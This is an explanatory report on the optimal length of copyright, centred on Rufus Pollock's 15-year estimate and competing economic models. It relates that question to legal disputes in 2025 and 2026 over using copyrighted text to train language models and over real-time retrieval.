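# Optimal Copyright Length and Payment for AI Training Data

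## What does copyright give a writer, and what does AI training use?

Copyright is a time-limited legal right to stop other people from copying or selling a work. A writer who holds it can charge for copies or sell the right to a publisher. For centuries, people have argued about how long it should last. In 1841 the historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay told the British House of Commons that authors ought to earn money and that a monopoly was the least bad way to pay them, but that this evil "ought not to last a day longer than is necessary". In *How Long Should Copyright Last?* (2009), the economist Rufus Pollock takes Macaulay's sentence as a fair statement of the problem and tries to quantify it.

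In the 2020s the copyright debate expanded to include AI training. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn language from enormous quantities of text, most of it by people who expected only human readers. Copyright still covers much of that text. This report calls its writers contributors, including novelists, newspapers and people who answer questions on forums. Some contributors want a training claim, a legal right to refuse the use of their text in training or to collect payment for it.

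### Why text needs a right to exclude

Economists call an article a non-rival good because, unlike a loaf of bread, one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else. Such goods are cheap to share but hard to sell. A writer spends the same months on a book whether it finds ten readers or ten million, while a rival who copies the finished book skips those months and can sell it for the cost of a copy, which is close to nothing on the web. The writer then has no way to earn back the cost of writing. Copyright gives the writer the exclusive right to sell copies for a limited time, so the price can stay above the cost of a copy.

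Suppose a writer spends $3,000 worth of time on a beekeeping handbook, and sending someone a copy costs nothing. Five hundred people want the handbook. One hundred of them would pay up to $25, another hundred up to $20, and the other three groups of a hundred up to $15, $10 and $5.

| Price | Buyers | Writer's revenue | Reader benefit | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 100 | $2,500 | $0 | $5,000 |
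| $20 | 200 | $4,000 | $500 | $3,000 |
| $15 | 300 | $4,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| $10 | 400 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $500 |
| $5 | 500 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $0 |
| $0 | 500 | $0 | $7,500 | $0 |

Reader benefit is the most that buyers would have paid, minus what they did pay. A writer with copyright charges $15, takes in $4,500 and covers the $3,000. But two hundred people who would have got $5 or $10 of use from a copy go without it. Deadweight loss is the value lost when the price keeps out people who would pay more than a copy costs to make. Here it is $1,500, which neither the writer nor anyone else receives.

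Without copyright, rivals push the price to zero, all five hundred people read the handbook, and the writer loses $3,000. Whether copyright is better depends on whether she would write the handbook without it. If she needs the revenue, there is no handbook without copyright, and the $1,500 that copyright loses is small next to the $6,000 that she and her readers would have shared. If she would have written it anyway, for a salary, a reputation or an interest in bees, copyright moves $4,500 from readers to her and destroys another $1,500 with no benefit in return. Pollock's analysis depends on the same question. Much of the web seems to fall into the second case, since people answer strangers' questions on forums without expecting any revenue.

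Pollock uses *Wat Tyler* to illustrate how much a copyright price can limit access. The poet Robert Southey wrote this radical play in his youth, and pirates printed it in 1817, when he was Poet Laureate and no longer radical. Southey could not enforce his copyright. A book of that length normally sold for a little over ten shillings in a run of 500 or 1,000 copies. The pirates' editions sold for two shillings, then one, then a quarter of a shilling and less, and total sales came to something like 60,000. The lower prices surely widened access, but the size of the effect is harder to trust, because the Laureate's embarrassment was itself a reason to buy, and because 500 or 1,000 copies is a typical print run, not an estimate of what *Wat Tyler* would have sold at full price.

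The same trade-off between incentive and access applies to each year of the copyright term, the number of years a work stays under copyright. If the term is one year longer, every future writer can expect one more year of revenue, so a few more works appear. In return, the public pays monopoly prices for another year on every work that would otherwise have become free. The gain from each added year shrinks as the term grows, because most works sell less as they age, which economists call cultural decay, and because people value distant money less than money now. At a discount rate of 6% a year, a dollar due in twenty years is worth about 30 cents today, and a dollar due in fifty years is worth about 5 cents. The loss shrinks more slowly, because a longer term keeps more works under copyright at once. Economists have tried to calculate the optimal term, the length at which the gain from one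 more year equals the loss.

### How long copyright lasts today

In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The main international treaty, the Berne Convention, sets a minimum of life plus 50. Copyright begins when the author writes the work down, without registration or notice, although American authors must register before they can sue in the United States. For works that belong to an employer, and for anonymous or pseudonymous works, the American term is 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first.

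None of this depends on what the work is, how long it took or whether its author wanted to be paid. If someone aged 30 posts advice on a forum under her own name in 2026 and dies at 80, the copyright in her post lasts until the end of 2146, as it would for a novel. The post needs some originality, but the bar is low. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a US appeals court opinion, found enough of a "creative spark" in Westlaw's headnotes, which are summaries of points of law in court decisions. Westlaw's editors try to keep them within 800 characters and mostly use the court's own language. A three-paragraph forum answer about a leaking boiler would presumably be original enough too.

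### What training does with text

A developer first gathers text by crawling the web and saving pages, then adds existing collections and books, which it buys, scans or, in some cases, pirates. Software removes menus, duplicates and junk, then splits the remaining text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model begins as billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. Given a stretch of text, it predicts the next token. The training program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more likely. This process is repeated an enormous number of times, and later rounds with smaller sets of examples train the model to answer questions.

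Montgomery-Reeves describes machine learning as a program improving at a task by analysing examples of inputs paired with outputs. For a language model, ordinary prose contains both, since each word is the correct output for the words before it. Nobody has to label anything, so almost any text is useful, including the boiler answer as well as the novel.

Training produces a model's parameters, which do not contain the text as a file would. A model can reproduce some of the text it was trained on, but not most of it. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), by an Emory law professor who generally thinks training is lawful, cites work by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues on extracting memorised pieces of copyrighted books from models with downloadable parameters.

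Training differs from retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches a page to answer a particular question. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Google's Gemini gathers information from the web in real time, often from news articles, to make its answers more accurate and current. The fetched article goes into the model's input along with the question, and the model writes an answer from it without changing its parameters. A reader who gets the gist from the chatbot may never visit the newspaper. Training uses an article once or a few times among billions of documents, months before anyone asks a question, and the article's contribution to any later answer is usually too small to trace.

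Text that already exists is the stock, and the new text people write each year is the flow. A model trained in 2026 draws overwhelmingly on the stock, whereas retrieval for news depends on the flow. Payment can encourage people to write new text, but a post from 2011 already exists with or without it.

### Whose text it is

The person who wrote a text and the person who could bring a claim over it are often different people.

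| Contributor | Who usually holds the copyright | Consequence for a training claim |
|---|---|---|
| Book authors | The author, who gives a publisher exclusive rights | The contract decides how they split any payment |
| Staff journalists | In the US, the employer | The newspaper claims, and the reporter does not |
| Freelancers | The writer, unless the contract assigns it | Varies commission by commission |
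| Academics | Often the journal's publisher | The publisher can license without asking the author |
| Bloggers | The writer | A clean claim, typically worth very little alone |
| Forum users | The poster, who has granted the site a broad licence | The site can often sell access to the posts |
| Wikipedia editors | The editor, under a public licence | Anyone may reuse the text with credit and on the same terms |

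Newspapers and publishers have lawyers and catalogues large enough to be worth negotiating over. Forum users are far more numerous, and in practice most of them would deal with the website rather than with an AI developer.

### The legal position in late 2026

No American statute deals with AI training. American courts apply fair use, which excuses some unlicensed copying. They weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. A use with a new purpose, which lawyers call a transformative use, is more likely to qualify.

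In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies within days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated books was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic later settled over the pirated books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found for the company, but said that in many cases the company should lose because of market dilution. A model trained on books can generate large numbers of competing books without copying a line from any of them, which could shrink the market for human authors and weaken their incentive to write. The plaintiffs lost because they had not brought evidence of this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* emphasises that both judges decided only on the records before them.

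Market dilution is where the legal argument comes closest to the economic one, because it concerns incentives. Alsup rejected it, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competitors. Sag objects that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative collective harms. This objection has some merit, because removing any one novel from the training data would not reduce the number of AI-generated works competing with human authors. But it is much stronger against a single author's suit than against the existence of the harm, which could be real even if it can't be attributed to the use of any one author's work.

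The first appeals court ruling on AI training went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million court opinions, which anyone may copy for free. To provide training data, a contractor wrote some 25,000 memos that paired legal questions with good and bad answers, and drew many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes. In 2023, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware largely refused to decide the matter without a trial. After studying the material more closely, he changed his mind and held in February 2025 that copying 2,243 of the headnotes was infringement. The Third Circuit agreed on 29 September 2026. It called the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026) because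 ROSS was building a direct competitor to Westlaw and advertised it as one.

It is uncertain how widely the ruling applies. The judges noted that ROSS's tool was not generative, since it returned existing passages and wrote nothing. Before the appeal was argued, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had also pointed to the low creativity of the headnotes and the unusually direct competition. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test the reasoning in the generative AI cases almost at once.

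The largest of those cases is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein has a dozen or so combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Authors Guild sued in September 2023 and The New York Times that December. The authors asked for judgment without a trial on 4 September 2026, according to the Authors Guild (2026), and Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, counts 56 outside briefs that Stein accepted on 6 November. The briefs disagree about whether training text can be licensed, which bears directly on payment. Sag says that licensing text at the scale of the internet is impossible, while the Copyright Alliance (2026), which speaks for rightsholders, says robust markets for training licences already exist. Sag could be right about forum posts and the Alliance about newspaper archives. The case was still undecided in November. If Stein finds that training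 infringes, the claim will last as long as the copyright, and if he finds that it is fair use, there will be no claim. Neither ruling would change the length of copyright.

In October 2026 a California judge seemed open to Anthropic's defence that training on song lyrics is fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that at a later hearing the court found the company's arguments "slippery". In early November a California judge dismissed music publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counts eight AI copyright suits filed that month.

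Other jurisdictions have statutory exceptions to copyright. A 2019 EU directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) in scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and rightsholders cannot object. Anyone else, including companies, may do the same unless the rightsholder has opted out, which for web pages must be done in a machine-readable form. Britain allows mining only for non-commercial research. Japan and Singapore are more permissive and have no opt-out, though Japan excludes uses that unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

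It has been unclear whether the EU's mining exception covers language models, because the directive predates the chatbots. The Court of Justice's first case on generative AI is *Like Company v Google*, which a Hungarian web publisher brought over Gemini. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Maciej Szpunar (2026) advised the court on 3 November to decline the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He analysed them anyway, and concluded that training involves copying but that applying the exception to it neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably prejudices rightsholders. His opinion does not bind the judges.

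Szpunar was less accommodating on retrieval. In his view, fetching and reusing news articles in real time can, in some circumstances, infringe a separate right that the same directive gives to press publishers. That right lasts two years, counted from the January after publication, while the copyright in the same article can easily last a century.

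## How do economists work out the best length of copyright?

To judge either period, the two years or the century, an economist would ask whether the last year of protection did more good than harm. Pollock estimates that the best length for copyright is about 15 years. He drafted the calculation at Cambridge in 2007 and published it in 2009 in a paper whose title begins *Forever Minus a Day?* The title refers to a proposal by Jack Valenti, then the American film industry's chief lobbyist. The US Constitution allows copyright only for "limited times", and Valenti proposed a limit of forever less one day.

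The calculation assumes that copyright exists only to benefit the public, which not everyone accepts. Pollock defends this view in *Talk at ATRIP Conference*, arguing that copyright is not a natural right of authors. He points out that every country lets copyright expire, and that it covers toothpaste adverts as well as great literature. Someone who thinks writers own their words as they own their houses will not care much whether the public would gain from ending copyright after 15 years. Pollock sets aside an author's right to be named and to object to distortions of the work, which could last for a different period.

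### What one more year brings and costs

To compare the gain and loss from an extra year of copyright directly, an economist would need to measure how many new works it prompts, what those works are worth to the public, and how much access the public loses to everything already published. That requires knowing the demand for every work, including works not yet made. In *Forever Minus a Day?*, the slides of a talk at Stanford, Pollock (2008) says there is "NO WAY" to do this, so he uses ratios, which are easier to estimate.

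Suppose people in some country publish 1,000 works a year, and the average work would give the public $100 of value in its first year if it were free to everyone. Those two figures are arbitrary, but the rest are Pollock's. A work's revenue and its value to the public both fall by about 5% a year. Creators discount future money at 6% a year. Copyright destroys an eighth of a work's value each year it applies. The copyright term is 15 years, and parliament is considering adding a year.

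A work aged 15 earns about 48% of what it earned when new, and its creator values a dollar 15 years away at about 42 cents. The extra year is therefore worth about 20 cents to the creator for every dollar of first-year revenue. The existing term is worth $8.07 per dollar of first-year revenue, so the extension raises the creator's return by 2.5%. Pollock assumes that output rises in the same proportion, which means 25 more works a year. These works weren't worth making under the shorter term, so they are presumably weaker than average, and Pollock values them at 12.9% of the average. Each one is worth $12.90 in its first year, loses value at the same rate as other works, and brings the public about $253 over its life. The total gain is about $6,280.

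The extra year also keeps 1,000 works aged 15 under copyright. Each would be worth $48 that year without copyright, and copyright destroys about $6 of that value, for a total loss of about $6,010. This is less than the gain, so parliament should add the year. The table repeats this calculation for other starting points.

| Current term (years) | Extra works a year from one more year | Gain from the extra works | Loss on existing works |
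|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | $32,900 | $9,790 |
| 10 | 50 | $12,920 | $7,670 |
| 15 | 25 | $6,280 | $6,010 |
| 16 | 22 | $5,500 | $5,730 |
| 30 | 4 | $1,040 | $2,890 |
| 50 | 0.5 | $116 | $1,090 |
| 100 | 0.002 | $0.54 | $95 |

At 16 years, the loss from another year of copyright begins to exceed the gain, so parliament should stop extending the term. In a country that publishes 1,000 works a year, extending a 100-year term by one year would lead to about one extra work every 400 years. A term of life plus 70 lasts roughly 100 years for a work written in middle age.

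As the term grows, the gain falls much faster than the loss. Creators value distant revenue less both because the work will be old and because they have to wait for the money, while the public values an old work less only because of its age. Pollock's best term is short mainly because creators discount for the wait. If they did not, his other numbers would give a best term of about 49 years.

The comparison is between copyright terms that never change, after each has been in force long enough that the public has works of every age and creators publish the same number each year. Pollock ignores the transition from one term to another.

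### The formula

Pollock's condition for the best term, S, is:

d(S) / DB(S) × (B(∞) − α × B(S)) = θ, where θ = α / (s × γ)

The left side is the gain from one more year and θ is the loss, with their common factors divided out. The year of publication is year zero in the sums.

| Symbol | Meaning | At 15 years | At 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| d(S) | What a dollar S years away is worth to a creator now | 0.4173 | 0.3936 |
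| DB(S) | A work's revenue over the term, decayed and discounted, per dollar of first-year revenue | 8.073 | 8.254 |
| B(S) | A work's value to the public over the term, decayed only, as a multiple of its first-year value | 11.380 | 11.838 |
| B(∞) | The same sum over the work's whole life | 21 | 21 |
| α | Share of a work's potential value that copyright destroys while it lasts | 0.125 | 0.125 |
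| γ | Value of the last work to appear, as a share of the average work's | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| s | Supply elasticity: percentage rise in works for a 1% rise in revenue | 1 | 1 |
| Left side | Gain from one more year | 1.012 | 0.931 |
| θ | Loss from one more year | 0.969 | 0.969 |

At 15 years, 0.4173 divided by 8.073 is 0.0517, and the bracket is 21 minus an eighth of 11.380, or 19.578. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 1.012. The loss, θ, is 0.125 divided by 0.129, or 0.969, so the gain is still larger. At 16 years the gain is 0.931, which is less than the loss. The two are equal at about 15.5 years, which Pollock reports as 15.

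The formula doesn't include the number of works or their dollar value, because doubling either would double both the gain and the loss. It also doesn't include the value of a work at age S, because age reduces the creator's extra revenue and the public's extra loss by the same percentage. The rate of decay still affects the best term through the sums. If works lose value slowly, each new one benefits the public for longer and is more worth encouraging, so the best term is longer.

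The figure of 14 years, which also circulates, comes from an earlier version of Pollock's *Forever Minus a Day?* (2007). That version left out a small term for the extra value that new works provide once their own copyright has expired. Pollock put the term back in August 2007 and explained on his website that this raised the estimate from 14 years to 15.

### Where the numbers come from

Pollock uses discount rates from 4% to 9%, based on figures others had used in arguments about copyright. Seventeen economists who opposed the 1998 American extension used 7%. The economist Stan Liebowitz used 5% in a submission for the international recording industry, and the accountancy firm PwC used 9% in a report for the British one. It's a little odd that the highest rate comes from a group lobbying for longer copyright, because at 9% a dollar due in fifty years is worth about a cent today and can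 hardly encourage anyone to record a song.

Pollock uses a cultural decay rate of 2% to 9%, with 5% as the default. His main source is the *Review of the Economic Evidence Relating to an Extension of the Term*, which Cambridge's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law wrote in 2006 for a British government inquiry. It reports PwC's estimates of 3% to 10% a year, based on the music industry's own data. Pollock checked these estimates against British sales and found similar rates for music and faster ones for books.

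An average can hide the works that last, though. In *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright*, Liebowitz and Margolis used this point as part of their answer to opponents of the American extension. Of the 91 bestsellers from the 1920s in their sample, 54% were still in print 58 years later, against 33% of the other books. Pollock replied that being in print is weak evidence of how many copies a book sells, and that publishers and record labels own large portfolios, so the average is what matters to them as investors. He also argued that if old successes are mostly works that succeeded when they were new, the money from a longer term goes to people who are already rich, and they are the least likely to produce more because of it.

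Recent prices give some support to the view that decay slows with age. *Music as an Asset Class* (2026) finds that buyers of music royalties pay more per dollar of current income for older songs. If the rate of decay were constant, age should make no difference. Investors presumably bid for songs that have lasted, so this doesn't show that the typical song fades more slowly with age. But if decay does slow after the first years, B(∞) is larger than Pollock assumes and the best term is somewhat longer.

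The deadweight loss, α, is harder to measure, because it depends on people who didn't buy. Pollock starts from a 2004 study of file-sharing among college students by Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel, which implied a deadweight loss of about 36% of sales. To turn this into a share of a work's value, he assumes that sellers keep half of sales as surplus and that buyers gain between two and five times as much as sellers. The ratio is then between 0.12 and 0.24. He cautiously adopts a lower range, 0.05 to 0.2, which favours longer copyright, and uses the midpoint, 0.125, in the 2008 version. The beekeeping handbook, which loses $1,500 of a possible $7,500, would be at the top of his range, and a straight-line demand curve gives 0.25. He also applies the same α to works of every age, although he suspects that the proportion rises as a work loses value. The trouble of finding and paying for an obscure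 old book doesn't shrink along with its value.

γ describes how much weaker the extra works are. Pollock assumes that total sales follow a power law, a curve on which each additional work adds less than the one before. At 0.129, doubling the number of works on sale would raise total sales by only about 9%. The figure comes from research on Amazon's book sales, which gave estimates from 0.048 to 0.166. To get from there to value, he assumes that a work's worth to the public is proportional to its sales.

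He also has to assume that people make the most profitable works first, so that the extra ones come from the bottom of the sales ranking. This seems to me the most doubtful step, because Pollock himself says that the best works come first only "to some extent", and writers and publishers are notoriously bad at predicting what will sell. If nobody could predict it at all, the extra works would be as good as the average one, γ would be 1, and the formula would give about 47 years. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but Amazon's rankings can't show where, because they record how books sold, not how well anyone expected them to sell.

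Any figure for supply elasticity is close to a guess. Pollock says he knows of almost no relevant data, argues for a value around 1, and treats 0.5 to 1.5 as reasonable. The elasticity could even be negative for some people. Frederic Scherer argues in a 2008 paper, summarised in *RERCI Articles* (the journal listing of the Society for Economic Research on Copyright Issues), that Verdi composed less once copyright had made him rich, though his wealth may have tempted others into composing.

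### How far the answer moves

Changing one number at a time, with the others at their defaults, shows which of them matter most.

| Parameter | Pollock's range | Best term at the low end | Best term at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 4% to 9% | 18 years | 13 years |
| Cultural decay | 2% to 9% | 25 years | 11 years |
| Deadweight loss (α) | 0.05 to 0.2 | 29 years | 10 years |
| Value of the extra works (γ) | 0.048 to 0.166 | 6 years | 19 years |
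| Supply elasticity (s) | 0.5 to 1.5 | 9 years | 21 years |

Pollock's own table moves decay, discounting and deadweight loss together, with s at 1 and γ at 0.129.

| Cultural decay | Discount rate | α | Best term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 0.05 | 51.8 years |
| 3.5% | 5% | 0.07 | 30.7 years |
| 5% | 6% | 0.10 | 18.5 years |
| 6.5% | 7% | 0.15 | 10.6 years |
| 8% | 8% | 0.20 | 6.5 years |

He then calculated a probability distribution for the best term across his ranges, holding only γ fixed. The 99th percentile is 38 years and the 99.9th is 47. The published abstract calls the 38-year figure a 99% confidence interval, which could mislead readers used to statistics, because the distribution shows only how much the answer varies if the true values lie within Pollock's ranges. Because γ is fixed, it also leaves out the uncertainty about whether extra works are really so much weaker than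 average.

Because the supply response s is a guess, it is worth testing values outside the range of 0.5 to 1.5. If creators hardly respond to money and s is 0.1, the best term falls to about one year. A 50-year term is best only if s is about 9. A 100-year term requires an s of about 176, which means a 1% rise in expected revenue would nearly triple the number of works. Uncertainty about supply therefore makes it hard to tell whether the best term is 5 years or 25, but a 100-year term is very unlikely to be best.

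In the 2007 draft, Pollock also calculated how small the deadweight loss would have to be for an 80-year term to be right. His answer was about 4% of a work's value, even with decay at 1% and a discount rate of 2%. This looks like a slip, because his formula gives about 8% at those rates and 4% when decay is 3%. A loss of 8% is well inside his own range for α, so an 80-year term is possible in the model if decay and discount rates are that low. But both rates are lower than any he considers plausible. At the bottom of his ranges, with 2% decay and a 4% discount rate, the loss would have to be under 2%.

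A 15-year term would let people read many more books for free. In a count of 3.46 million books, Pollock found that 19% were out of copyright under the law of 2009, and that 75% would have been out of copyright with a 15-year term.

### Why the best level of protection may be falling

The 2007 draft also contains general results that need no data and apply to any aspect of copyright's strength, including how much it covers and how long it lasts. One is that the level of protection that produces the most works is always too strong. At that level, a little more protection brings out no new works but still reduces public access, so a little less would be better.

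When works become cheaper to make, the best level of protection tends to fall. People create more at any given level, so an extra year of copyright brings out fewer additional works, and those works are worth less to a public that already has plenty. There are also more works for copyright to restrict. But lower costs also raise the net benefit of each new work, which favors more protection. Pollock thinks this effect is unlikely to outweigh the others but can't rule it out. His proposition therefore assumes that cheaper production lowers the value of one more work or, less strictly, the value of the works that a little more protection would bring out.

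Digital technology made copying cheaper as well, and the usual argument in the 1990s was that easier piracy called for stronger copyright. Pollock replies that this argument leaves out the fall in the cost of making originals. When both costs fall, his result also requires that total output has risen, which he thinks it clearly has. The version he published that December is more guarded than the draft. According to SERCI's *RERCI Articles*, it says that the best level of protection is "likely" to fall as originals become cheaper to produce, but that technological change in general could raise or lower it.

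His other main result is that the best level of protection falls as works accumulate. The proof assumes that a medium starts with no works, as film did around 1900, that its stock of works never shrinks after allowing for decay, and that lawmakers set one level of protection permanently. The later they set it, the lower the best level is, until it settles at a long-run value. One reason is that a new work adds less when the stock is large, because a person could already spend a lifetime on nineteenth-century novels or classic Hollywood films. The other is that stronger protection restricts access to the whole stock, not only to new works, though this holds only if the change applies to existing works, as the American extension of 1998 did.

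The 15-year figure is an estimate of the best term in the long run, so a medium in its first decades would need a longer one. Earlier models, such as William Landes and Richard Posner's of 1989, implicitly assumed that no works existed yet. Because the best level of protection falls over time and legislatures find it very hard to take rights away, Pollock argues that a legislature that is unsure should choose too little protection over too much. Actual terms have instead grown, from 14 years with a possible 14 more under Britain's first copyright act of 1710 to the author's life plus 70 years. Pollock blames lobbying by the owners of valuable old works, who have most to gain from an extension just before their copyrights expire.

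### What Pollock leaves out

Pollock acknowledges two large omissions from the formula. The first is the reuse of earlier works. Writers and film-makers who build on a work still under copyright have to find the owner, ask permission and pay, and some give up. A longer term therefore discourages some new works while it encourages others, but the formula includes only the encouragement. Including reuse would probably shorten the best term.

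The other is investment in a work after publication, such as restoring a film or bringing out a new edition of a forgotten novel. An owner may not spend the money if rivals can immediately sell the result. Counting this investment would lengthen the optimal term, and models that give it enough weight can favour very long copyright. How much weight it deserves depends on whether owners of old works invest in them and whether other people would do the same work without an exclusive right.

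Pollock calculates a single copyright term for all media, though he takes the decay rates from music and books, the deadweight loss from students' downloads, and the value of extra works from Amazon. In his 2009 slides he says he could have made the numbers specific to each medium, but did not. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, finds his work instructive but notes that experts think the length should vary with the type of work and with whether creators can recover their costs in other ways, such as a paywall or advertising. An expensive film needs more encouragement than a home video, but a single term of 15 years would give both the same protection.

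## What other lengths have been proposed, and why do they differ?

Other economists' estimates of the best term range from two years to forever. In a 2016 report on intellectual property, Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the national government on economic policy, suggested 15 to 25 years from a work's creation, close to Pollock's 15 years. The Berne Convention stops Australia from adopting that term on its own.

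### How Boldrin and Levine get two years

The shortest estimate comes from *Growth and Intellectual Property* (Boldrin and Levine, 2006). Boldrin and Levine have argued elsewhere that copyright and patents generally do more harm than good, but here they used a standard model in which protection helps, so they expect their estimate to be too long if anything.

In the model, people write a book if its expected revenue covers the cost of writing it. Longer copyright raises the revenue, so a few more books become worth writing. To estimate how much those books add, Boldrin and Levine collected sales figures for hardback fiction published in four months of 2003 and 2004, with 1,200 to 1,300 titles in each month. They assumed that every novel costs about the same to write and that authors can foresee how well a successful book will sell. Near the bottom of the market, a 1% rise in writers' reward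 would lead to new novels that add only 0.03% to total revenue. Pollock's default numbers imply 0.129%, which is his supply elasticity of 1 multiplied by his value for the extra works.

Their formula for the best level of protection is:

φ = 1 / (1/νC + (νC − νM)/νC × (1 + ϒ)/ϒ)

φ is the share of a work's lifetime value, in today's money, that falls within the copyright term, and ϒ is the 0.03. νC and νM are what a work is worth to society without and with copyright, for each dollar its owner could earn from a monopoly. If demand is a straight line, they are $2 and $1.50, so copyright destroys a quarter of the value. The formula then gives a φ of 11%. If interest and decay together take 8% a year off a work's value, the first 11% has arrived after about a year and a half. Boldrin and Levine's own table has 13% and two years, which doesn't quite follow from their formula but hardly changes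 the answer.

The seven-year figure attributed to them is in the same table. It requires interest and decay to total only 2% a year, which in practice means the work never loses value.

The two-year figure also depends on which novels count as commercial. Boldrin and Levine get ϒ = 0.03 from books that earned about $2,000 through Ingram, a distributor with roughly a sixth of the market, so perhaps $12,000 in all. Earlier in the paper they call $5,000 through Ingram a plausible level, which would make ϒ 0.1 and the best term about four years.

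Most of the difference between the proposed terms of two and 15 years comes from two inputs. Using Pollock's 0.129 in Boldrin and Levine's formula raises the best term from a year and a half to about six years. Also replacing their deadweight loss of a quarter with Pollock's figure of an eighth raises it to about 12 years.

Boldrin and Levine also argue that protection should shrink as markets grow, because a larger audience pays for most works even with less protection. On their figures, a market that grows by 4% a year calls for about 1% less protection each year. They conclude that if 28 years was right at the start of the twentieth century, the right term now is little more than one year. But their rule implies a longer term than that, because a cut of 1% a year leaves 37% of the original protection after a century, which would turn 28 years into between five and ten.

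### What the last twenty years are worth to a writer

Most of the argument over copyright length in the United States has been about one law, the Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998. It added twenty years to every copyright. Copyright had previously lasted for the author's life plus 50 years, or 75 years for works made for employers. Eric Eldred, who published out-of-copyright books on the internet, challenged the law in the Supreme Court. Seventeen economists, including five Nobel laureates, supported him in a brief, *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998* (Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues, 2002). They ranged politically from Kenneth Arrow to Milton Friedman.

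The brief calculates how much the extra twenty years add to the value of a writer's expected royalties, but it doesn't propose a length. Suppose an author writes a book, lives another thirty years, and the book earns $1 every year. At an interest rate of 7%, the first 80 years of royalties are worth $14.22 on the day the author finishes the book. Years 81 to 100 add less than five cents, or 0.33%.

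| Interest rate | Gain for an individual author (80 to 100 years) | Gain for a work made for an employer (75 to 95 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.28% | 1.65% |
| 7% | 0.33% | 0.47% |
| 10% | 0.04% | 0.07% |

These percentages overstate the gain from the extension, since hardly any book earns as much in its hundredth year as in its first. If revenue falls by 5% a year, Pollock's default rate, the gain at 7% interest drops from 0.33% to about 0.007%.

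Much shorter terms also keep most of the reward. Landes and Posner (2003), in *Indefinitely Renewable Copyright*, calculate that a 25-year copyright is worth 92% as much as a perpetual one if revenue doesn't decay and the interest rate is 10%. In *Copyright reform and the incentive to create*, the economist Eli Dourado tested a return to 28 years, as the law professor Tom Bell had proposed. Dourado assumed that a work's revenue halves every ten years and discounted it at 2%, both of which he considered favorable to the case for longer terms. A 28-year copyright was then worth 10.76 times the first year's revenue and a 95-year copyright 11.73 times, so the shorter term keeps 91.8% of the value. He thinks that many creators would accept the 8.2% pay cut, and that those who left would produce something else that people want.

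Dourado invited critics to try their own numbers. If revenue takes thirty years to halve, a 28-year term keeps only 71% of the value at his discount rate, so the loss is more than modest. With the same revenue decline and a 7% discount rate, the term keeps 92%.

Tor and Oliar (2002), in *Incentives to Create under a “Lifetime-Plus-Years” Copyright Duration*, think that writers don't calculate the value of a copyright term, as the arguments above assume they do. People tend to overestimate how long they will live, and to judge a period as longer when it is described in parts, such as a lifetime and then fifty years. A term of life plus 50 years therefore encourages authors more than a fixed term of the same expected length. But from their own experiments and other research on how people value the distant future, they conclude that going from life plus 50 to life plus 70 adds a negligible incentive.

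### How a small payment could still matter

Liebowitz and Margolis object that a tiny increase in pay can have a large effect on output. If thousands of people would write a book for no less than $20,000 and expect to make $19,950, a 0.33% increase gives each of them another $66, and they all start writing. The seventeen economists had no evidence on how many people are this close to the amount they would need.

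Their stronger point is that the public benefits from a longer term well before it bears the costs. The brief described both the costs and the benefits of the extension for new works as small because they are distant. The extra royalties and the extra losses to readers do arrive 80 years from now, but a book that someone writes because of those royalties is available at once.

Pollock's country, which produces 1,000 works a year, shows how much this matters. Suppose each work would be worth $100 a year if free, with no decline over time, and copyright reduces that value by an eighth. The term is then extended from 80 years to 100 for new works only, and all amounts, including the public's losses, are discounted at 7%. At a supply elasticity of 1, the 0.33% rise in reward leads to 3.3 more works a year. If each is worth 12.9% of the average, the public gains about $540 from them in present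 value, which is less than the roughly $590 it loses on the other 1,000 works.

So the extension nearly breaks even, and an elasticity slightly above 1.1 would make it worthwhile. This leaves out what the extra writers could have done with their time. If their time is worth as much as their revenue, and revenue is half of a work's potential value, the gain falls to about $230 and the extension needs an elasticity of about 2.6 to break even. That is still far below the 176 that Pollock's formula requires for a 100-year term, because Pollock's comparison gives full weight to a reader who can't afford an old book today. In this version, that reader is more than 80 years away and counts for less than half a cent on the dollar.

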